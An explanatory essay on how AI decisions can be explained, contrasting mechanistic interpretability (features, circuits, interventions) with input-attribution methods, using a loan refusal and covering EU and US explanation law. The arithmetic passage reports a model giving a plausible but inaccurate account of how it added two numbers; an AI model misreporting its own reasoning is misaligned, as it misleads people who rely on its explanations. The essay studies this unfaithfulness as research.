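# Mechanistic explanations of individual AI decisions: what a credible account requires

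## Models, decisions and two ways of explaining them

A mechanistic explanation of an AI decision describes the internal computation that produced the decision and gives evidence that this computation did produce it. Researchers contrast it with input attribution, an older and more common practice that scores each part of a model's input by its influence on the output.

Suppose a bank gives a language model a written loan application and asks for one word, "approve" or "refuse". The applicant earns $52,000 a year, owes $31,000 and missed a payment two years ago. The model answers "refuse", and the applicant asks why. Input attribution gives the debt a high score and the missed payment and income lower ones, meaning that the debt counted most. A mechanistic account describes the steps the model computed to reach its answer. For example, the model may have combined debt and income into an internal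 estimate that the applicant was overstretched, which pushed the output towards "refuse".

Both answers could be true at once, but very different computations could produce the same high score for debt. The model may have compared the debt with the income, or it may have responded to the word "owes" regardless of the amount. The applicant would have good reason to object to the second computation and much less reason to object to the first.

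In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use two criteria to distinguish mechanistic work. The analysis must examine the model's internal states or components, and it must intervene on them to support causal claims. Input attribution shows which inputs matter but not what the model did with them.

### From text to a decision

Here, a decision is a single output or action of a model, such as a refusal, a diagnosis, or a command that a software agent runs. Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.

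A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. A program splits the loan application into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information within each position. In the loan case, attention might carry the size of the debt to the position where the model produces its answer, and an MLP there might turn debt and income into something like a ratio.

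Each part adds its result to the list it received. If h is the list that enters a layer, the standard design computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. (Attention also reads the lists at other positions, which this shorthand leaves out.) The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation. Because the parts only ever add, the last activation equals the starting list plus everything that the attention and MLP parts contributed on the way, so researchers can ask what any one part put in. Barez and colleagues count this as a main reason why transformers lend themselves to mechanistic analysis.

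After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 80% and "approve" 20%, the same applicant would get the loan in about one run out of five. An account of the computation can explain why the probability was 80%, but not why a particular draw produced "refuse" or "approve", because nothing inside the model determined that. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition under which a valid mechanistic explanation covers the network but not the sampling method.

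Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. The refusal then depends on hundreds or thousands of earlier sampled tokens, each produced by its own pass through the layers. Most methods for finding the responsible computation explain one token at a time, and Barez and colleagues regard extending them to long outputs as an open problem.

### Why access to every number is not an explanation

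Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every step of this process. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* records that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) of its model Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers. One token therefore produces 93 × 7,168 = 666,624 activation numbers. A loan application of 1,000 tokens produces about 667 million, not counting intermediate results within the layers. An auditor could record all of these numbers and still not know why the model refused the loan.

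Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this situation on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, as it ran three video games, tracking all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. This produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience, which revealed plenty of structure but did not come close to describing how the chip works.

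One of their experiments also shows how causal tests can mislead. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed. These perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that only that game needed, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one simple operation.

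A language model's decisions are harder to explain in one respect, because no engineer designed the computation. Models learn their own strategies during training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes these strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### Features, circuits and interventions

An explanation needs larger units than single numbers. The neuron, one number inside an MLP, looks like a natural choice, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in an image-recognition model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore look for patterns that run across many neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as "Texas" or "missed payment". (Elsewhere in machine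 learning the word often means an input variable, such as the applicant's income.)

Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction, which is a list of numbers the same length as the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a measure of how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also require that a feature's strength predict the presence of the concept and that the feature be causally relevant to the concept, so that raising or lowering the feature changes the related behaviour.

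A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together perform a task. In a simple case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found a route in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the word "Austin". A memorised shortcut operated alongside this route.

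Lindsey and colleagues had traced this route in a more readable imitation of the model, so it was still only a hypothesis about the model itself. They tested it with interventions, in which researchers change an internal state and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes the state, and patching replaces it with the state from another input. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

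This is good evidence that a Texas step existed and that the answer depended on it. But a short factual sentence is a favourable case, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the computation that took place, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader.

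An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an example from arithmetic shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had instead used two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

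The evidence for the last-digit feature goes beyond this one sum. The same feature was active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal article, where the volume number was 36 and the count of volumes started from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and described a different method, also unlike the one taught in school, in which the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it.

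The carrying story gives the right answer for 36 + 59 and for every other sum the model gets right, so matching outputs are a weak test of an explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. The carrying story does well on behavioural faithfulness, but its intermediate steps do not match the model's.

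Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may then be the worst case, since it gives the judge a reason to rely on the prediction. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They propose testing faithfulness separately and treating it as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so demanding perfect faithfulness would rule out every method. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

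### One decision, a general behaviour and a forecast

When a model refuses an application, we can ask three different questions: why it refused this application, how it treats missed payments, and whether it would refuse again.

Research on circuits has split into work on general behaviour and work on single cases. Barez and colleagues describe the first kind, which looks for the parts of a model behind a capability, such as comparing two numbers. Researchers define the capability by a set of test inputs, and a circuit succeeds if it reproduces the model's performance on that set. The second kind traces how features interacted to produce the output for a single input, as in the Dallas example. Neither kind of result can replace the other, because a circuit that accounts for most loan refusals may have played little part in a particular refusal, and the computation behind that refusal may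 never occur again.

Forecasting a model's behavior may not require explaining it. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran a reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each of many problems, and ten more times on versions with a piece of the problem removed. They then trained a second model to read a single run and predict how often the first model would repeat its answer and how much removing each piece would change it. The trained forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. A bank with such a tool could learn that a refusal was unstable, or that it depended on the missed payment, but the tool would not explain how the model got from the missed payment to the refusal.

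Many researchers nonetheless judge explanations by the predictions they make possible, and this is reasonable. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims about a model's interior to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An account of the loan refusal would be hard to take seriously if it implied nothing about what would happen with a smaller debt. An explanation should make good predictions, but the forecaster shows that something can predict well without explaining anything.

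Lee and colleagues also point out that explanations are better than forecasts at revealing when a reasonable-looking decision rests on a faulty or forbidden basis. For example, a model might infer an applicant's ethnicity from a postcode and use it in refusing the application, and the refusal alone would not show this.

### How the two approaches developed

Input attribution came to modern neural networks first. In 2014 Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to measure how sensitive an image classifier's output was to each pixel. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and both methods of scoring inputs are still widely used. Researchers had been looking inside networks for decades, but the current study of circuits dates from March 2020, when Olah and colleagues proposed that features, and the circuits that connect them, could be "rigorously studied and understood". Their evidence came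 from image models, in which they traced how simpler line detectors combined into a curve detector. In 2022 and 2023 other groups found circuits in language models, mostly for narrow tasks. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, automated methods could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and in March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues published traces of how a commercial model produced individual outputs.

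### What a credible account has to show

The loan applicant would need an account that offers much more than a list of features. It has to answer the question the applicant or a regulator asked, and provide something that input scores cannot. It has to trace a path from the application to the word "refuse", use interventions to show that the parts on this path caused the refusal, and state how much of the decision it leaves unexplained. It also has to rule out rival accounts that fit the same evidence, and show that a label such as "missed payment" accurately describes the internal state it is attached to. If the model wrote out its own reasons, someone has to check them, for instance by running the model again with the evidence changed. The method used to produce the account needs a record of success on models whose workings researchers already know before a bank or a hospital relies on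 it.

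## What an explanation of a decision must answer

An applicant who asks why a model refused a loan may want to know why it refused the loan rather than approving it, what would have changed the decision, how the model reached the decision, or whether it would decide the same way again. A good answer to one of these questions may not help with another, and only the third is directly about the model's mechanism.

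### Four questions about one refusal

The applicant with $52,000 of income, $31,000 of debt and one missed payment might first ask why the model answered "refuse" and not "approve". Philosophers call an answer to this kind of question a contrastive explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of several kinds of explanation and cites the philosopher Peter Lipton. Lipton argued in 1990 that a contrastive explanation must name something that helped cause the actual outcome and has no counterpart in the history of the alternative.

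The right answer therefore depends on the comparison. If we compare the applicant with a neighbour who had the same income and debt but never missed a payment and got a loan, the missed payment explains the refusal and the debt doesn't, because both people have it. If we instead compare the applicant with someone who also missed a payment but owed only $5,000 and got a loan, the debt explains the refusal.

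The comparison also determines which parts of the model matter. Before it computes probabilities, a language model gives every token a raw score, or logit. The gap between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

logit(refuse) − logit(approve) = ln(P(refuse) / P(approve))

If the two answers have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the gap between their scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. Some parts of the model may raise both scores equally, such as those that make it reply with one word because the bank asked for one. Their effects cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. These parts help explain why the model wrote "refuse" instead of a polite paragraph, but not why it refused instead of approving.

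Someone who hopes to get the loan next year will care more about what would have changed the answer. If the bank reruns the application with smaller debts and finds that the model favours "approve" once the debt falls to $20,000, the applicant can act on that. Kästner and Crook argue for mechanistic explanation in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they also regard methods that find such changes as crucial to people's ability to act in a world full of algorithmic decisions.

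The rerun does not show how the model reached its decision. The model might refuse when debt exceeds 40% of income, or it might refuse any debt above $25,000 whatever the income. Either rule would explain the refusal at $31,000 and the approval at $20,000. Raising the income to $80,000 while keeping the debt at $31,000 would distinguish them, because the debt is then 39% of income and the model would approve the loan under the first rule but refuse it under the second. Further reruns can rule out more candidate rules without anyone examining the model's internals, but they cannot rule out all of them. An auditor who wants to know how the model will treat untested applications may therefore need to examine those internals.

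If the program draws the model's output at random, the model may refuse an application once and approve it the next time. With an 80% probability of refusal, someone who submitted the same application three times would have a 49% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8³). The bank can remove this randomness by having the program always pick the most likely token. But a slight change of wording might still turn the refusal into an approval, and the applicant could reasonably complain about that too.

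### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means.

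A mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

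The Court of Justice held instead that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain. The Court added that, for credit profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

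So a company can satisfy this duty without describing a mechanism. A few sentences reporting the results of reruns with a smaller debt might be enough. But the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is only plausible. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet gave her, the company has to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims that information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

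A judge may therefore receive the full workings while the applicant receives a short explanation. If the decision came from a conventional scoring formula, the judge can check the explanation against it. But a language model's full workings are billions or trillions of weights, and the judge could not check the explanation by reading them. A mechanistic account could be useful evidence in such a case, although the judgment does not require one.

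Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a further right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes based on a model's output. Those affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might explain that a loan officer followed the model's recommendation and that the debt and the missed payment were the main grounds. The article does not require an account of the model's internal steps. It covers only certain high-risk systems and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

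It is unclear whether Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies yet. Article 113 originally set a general starting date of August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the postponed provisions as sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But Article 6(2), which classifies a credit model as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

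Someone refused a loan by a bank in late 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR, which may still apply if a loan officer was involved. In its 2023 *SCHUFA Holding* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants a right to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. But under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so these rules don't require a description of the mechanism behind the decision.

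Even so, the accuracy of a short reason can depend on the mechanism. One of the standard reasons on Regulation B's sample form is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which seems to fit the refused applicant well. It implies that something compared the debt with the income. If the model had responded to the word "owes" regardless of the amount, the notice would be false. Reruns with different incomes would probably expose the error, so the lender might still not have to look inside the model. (Lenders with simple scoring formulas can read the reasons off the formula.)

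### Published criteria for an explanation

Researchers have set themselves more demanding standards than these laws do. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic work:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance that a method assigns to a part matches the effect of intervening on that part.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the named parts account for.
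- Stability: whether the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed or a reworded input.
- Causal validity: whether the named parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability: whether the explanation helps people, for instance to predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors.

They want researchers to report all five, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines, because published work often relies on carefully selected examples. They also warn that the field has tended to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

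Most of their scores are averages over many inputs. One measure of completeness is the share of inputs on which intervening on the named parts has more than a minimum effect. A circuit can score 95% on this measure even if the case of the applicant asking for an explanation is in the other 5%.

Some of the measures do carry over to a single case. To test stability under rewording, an auditor could rewrite one application several ways without changing the facts, and intervene on the same part of the model each time. If s is the effect on the output, the score is

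1 − Var(s) / E(s²)

where Var is the variance across the rewordings and E is the average. Effects of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 1. Effects of 3, 1, 3 and 1 have a variance of 1 and an average square of 5, so they give 0.8. Effects of 2, −2, 2 and −2 give 0: the part pushes towards refusal in half the versions and towards approval in the other half. It may have contributed to the refusal of the application as written, but it would be misleading to present it as the model's reason for refusing someone with these finances.

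In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a single, stricter criterion, explanatory faithfulness. They formally define it as how closely an explanation's intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs. An explanation therefore fails if nobody can locate its steps in the model.

The definition needs a range of inputs because, with only one loan application, a recording of every activation would match the model perfectly without explaining the decision. An explanation of one refusal must therefore imply something about what the model would compute for other applications. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect an explanation to compress what it explains by using regularities, which a recording does not do.

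*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, derives eight requirements for the whole audit process from what regulators need. Experts in the relevant domain, such as medicine or finance, define the safety properties. Technical auditors then locate the circuits involved and validate them. The findings must be translated into the experts' concepts, with an estimate of coverage, and any correction to the model must be checked for persistence and side effects. According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage.

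The proposals differ most over whether the reader must be able to understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition compares an explanation with the model, so a faithful explanation could still be far too technical for a loan officer. Barez and colleagues would test whether people gain anything from the explanation, and the auditing requirements include a translation into terms that domain experts already use. The Court of Justice also requires an intelligible explanation. But each simplification can introduce new errors. If an auditor finds a circuit and the bank tells the applicant "you were overstretched", someone has to check that the circuit matches the model and that the bank's sentence accurately describes the circuit.

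These criteria also don't set a clear pass mark. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not specify how close a match must be. A bank could use either standard to compare two explanations of a refusal, but not to certify that either is good enough.

### Whether a good explanation has to describe a mechanism

Philosophers of science have long argued over this question, especially for biology and neuroscience. One influential group, the new mechanists, holds that scientists often explain why something happens by explaining how it happens. Rabiza applies their approach to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they produce the phenomenon. Researchers break the system's behaviour into smaller functions, find the part that performs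 each one, and sometimes rebuild the whole from what they have learned.

Rabiza's example is a study in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI inferred the algorithm used by curve detectors in an image model, then set out to build it into a new network from scratch. This is a demanding test of understanding, and a list of the pixels that most influenced the output would not help anyone pass it.

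Kästner and Crook argue for mechanistic explanations using the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. An attribution method could correctly highlight the label, but that would not explain why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and similar errors easy to predict.

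The opposing view is that an explanation can be causal without being mechanistic. James Woodward, its best-known defender, holds that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different. On this view, "with a debt of $20,000 the model would have approved the loan" is already an explanation, and describing the model's inner parts is worthwhile only if it supports more statements of this kind. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such criticism may apply to neural networks as well as brains, and observe that much of the dispute depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism".

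A simple case supports the critics. One model refuses a loan when the debt is more than 40% of income, and another refuses when the income is less than two and a half times the debt. They perform different calculations but give every applicant the same answer, so no applicant has a reason to care which one the bank uses.

However, this argument depends on the two models agreeing on every possible input, and no one can test every application someone might write. CLIP shows how a model can behave sensibly on ordinary inputs and go wrong on one that its testers did not think of. Knowing the mechanism is valuable because it can reveal such cases in advance. That matters more to a regulator, who is responsible for future applicants, than to someone who wants to understand one refusal. Kästner and Crook themselves accept that other methods are enough to explain particular instances of a system's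 behaviour. Their argument is about understanding how the system works as a whole.

Supporters of mechanistic explanation also disagree about whether a model has one correct description. Williams and colleagues think it does not, just as a biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule without any of these being the only mechanistic level. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness as a match with the model's own internal explanation, which they argue is unique. If Williams and colleagues are right, one auditor could correctly describe the loan refusal as a comparison of debt with income, and another could correctly describe it as a sequence of attention and MLP operations. Each would have to state the level of description and the purpose it serves.

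Some decisions may also have no mechanism simple enough for anyone to understand. The contrary assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that humans can understand the algorithms that allow a network to generalise beyond its training data. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also accept that models sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules of thumb. If a loan refusal resulted from hundreds of small learned associations, none of them decisive, an auditor could trace them all and still have no short explanation of how the model reached its decision. The bank could still tell the applicant, accurately, how small the debt would have had to be for the loan to be approved.

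## Input attribution and what its scores can say

A bank that wants to explain a refusal without examining the model's internals will often use input attribution. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which are among the best-known methods, all calculate their scores by comparing the application with versions that lack some of its information. They differ in what they put in place of the missing information, which affects what the scores mean.

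### How the methods calculate their scores

LIME imitates the model near one input with a much simpler formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For a written loan application, a program makes thousands of copies, deletes a random selection of words from each one and runs the model on every copy. Each copy gets a weight that falls with its distance from the original:

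π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original, z is the copy, D measures the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The program then looks for a weighted sum of words, g, whose results are as close as possible to the model's outputs, f. It does this by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy still contains. The program also limits g to a small number of words so that a person can read it. If "owes" has a weight of 0.3 in g, deleting that word lowered the probability of refusal by roughly 0.3 in copies close to the original. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

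SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output, before taking any of the applicant's details into account. They add the details one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so a detail's score, called its Shapley value, is its average over all possible orders. For M inputs, the score of input i is

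φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so programs estimate the scores from a sample of these sets. Kernel SHAP, a popular version, estimates them with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

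Integrated gradients uses calculus. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input increases slightly, and it can mislead if taken only at the applicant's own values. Suppose the probability of refusal rises with debt up to $25,000 and then stays flat. At $31,000 the gradient is zero, although the debt may explain the whole refusal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, x′, to the actual input, x:

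IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the actual input x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A typical baseline is a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The method takes 20 to 300 runs of the model and needs access to the weights, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the outputs.

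Sundararajan and colleagues also require an attribution method to give the same scores to any two networks whose outputs match on every input, however different their internals. This is sensible if the aim is to divide credit among inputs, but it means that integrated gradients, by design, cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP cannot do so either, because they use only the outputs.

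### Two models with the same scores

Scores can also fail to separate models that make different decisions. Suppose that a bank looks for two warning signs, a high debt and a missed payment. Model A refuses an applicant who has both signs, and Model B refuses an applicant who has either. Writing 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval gives:

| Signs present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
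| One | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant with both signs gets a refusal from both models. To find the Shapley value of the debt, measured against an applicant with neither sign, we average its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second:

Model A: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

Model B: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

By symmetry, the missed payment also scores ½ in both models. An applicant who saw these scores could not tell whether paying off the debt would help, because it would reverse the decision under Model A but not under Model B.

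Integrated gradients gives the same result if we extend the models smoothly to values between 0 and 1, as x₁x₂ for Model A and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for Model B. On the straight line from neither sign to both, where both inputs equal α, the gradient with respect to the debt is α in Model A and 1 − α in Model B. Both gradients average ½ over the line.

LIME can distinguish the two models, depending on its settings. Suppose the original application has a weight of 1, the versions with one sign removed each have a weight of ½, and the version with both removed has a weight of ¼. The best-fitting formula then gives each sign a score of ⅔ in Model A and ⅓ in Model B. If all four versions have equal weight, each sign scores ½ in both models. An analyst who chose a large σ, which makes the weights nearly equal, would therefore miss a distinction that matters a great deal to the applicant.

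A different baseline can also distinguish the models. If we compare the applicant with a neighbour who missed a payment but has low debt, the debt scores 1 and the missed payment scores 0 for Model A. Both signs score 0 for Model B, because it would refuse the neighbour too.

### How the baseline changes the scores

Even the sign of a score can depend on the baseline. Suppose a bank uses a linear model in which an applicant's risk score rises by 0.02 for every $1,000 of debt. Lundberg and Lee show that, when a linear model's inputs are independent, an input's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by its value minus the average value. If the average applicant owes $20,000, a debt of $31,000 scores 0.02 × (31 − 20) = 0.22. If the bank instead uses a comparison group that owes $40,000 on average, the same debt scores −0.18. The debt then counts in the applicant's favour rather than against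 them, although the model hasn't changed.

SHAP also needs a way to fill in the inputs left out of a set. One option is to draw their values at random from other applicants, but this can create unrealistic combinations, such as a very low income with an enormous mortgage. The alternative, using only values that fit the inputs already in the set, avoids this problem but can give credit to an input that the model ignores.

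Suppose that half of all applicants have high debt, and that the same half also has many credit cards. The model outputs 1 (refuse) for applicants with high debt and 0 for everyone else, without using the number of cards. Its average output is 0.5, so the two inputs' scores for a refused applicant add up to 0.5. With random filling, the debt gets 0.5 and the cards get 0. With realistic filling, each gets 0.25, because the number of cards predicts the decision as well as the debt does. The second result can help someone predict the model's decisions, but it would be wrong to tell the applicant that the model used the number of cards.

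Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A score of 0.5 for debt means little unless the bank also states what it compared the applicant with and how it filled in the missing information.

### What mathematicians have proved

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the two-sign example is widespread. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

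They consider someone who sees the scores and wants to know how the model behaves when one input changes, for instance whether a somewhat larger debt would raise or lower the output. This person can use any rule to get from the scores to an answer. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all the models where the output rises, and its sensitivity is the same for all the models where it falls. The theorem states that, for every rule,

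specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both and so already reaches this limit.

A model that uses only the debt shows why. If the baseline is no debt, completeness requires the score to equal f(31,000) − f(0). Suppose this is 0.8. The probability of refusal could rise steadily from 0 to 0.8, or it could climb to 0.9 at $28,000 and then fall to 0.8 at $31,000. The score is 0.8 in both cases, but borrowing slightly more would hurt the applicant in the first case and help in the second. For models with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any score can occur together with any behaviour near the applicant.

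The proof assumes that the input varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions, as moderately sized neural networks are. A word that is either present or absent takes only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the scores of single words in a loan application. The two-sign example shows that those scores can still have similar problems.

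The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't apply to LIME, because LIME isn't complete, or to plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for sufficiently small changes. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. The theorem also concerns guarantees across all possible models, so it leaves open whether SHAP works well on the models people actually train.

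In one study, researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one of them credit applications) and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increasing or decreasing it gave the higher output. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted this direction and whether the scores identified the inputs to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images.

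They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that doesn't exist. That many runs may be affordable for a small credit model but would be expensive for a large language model.

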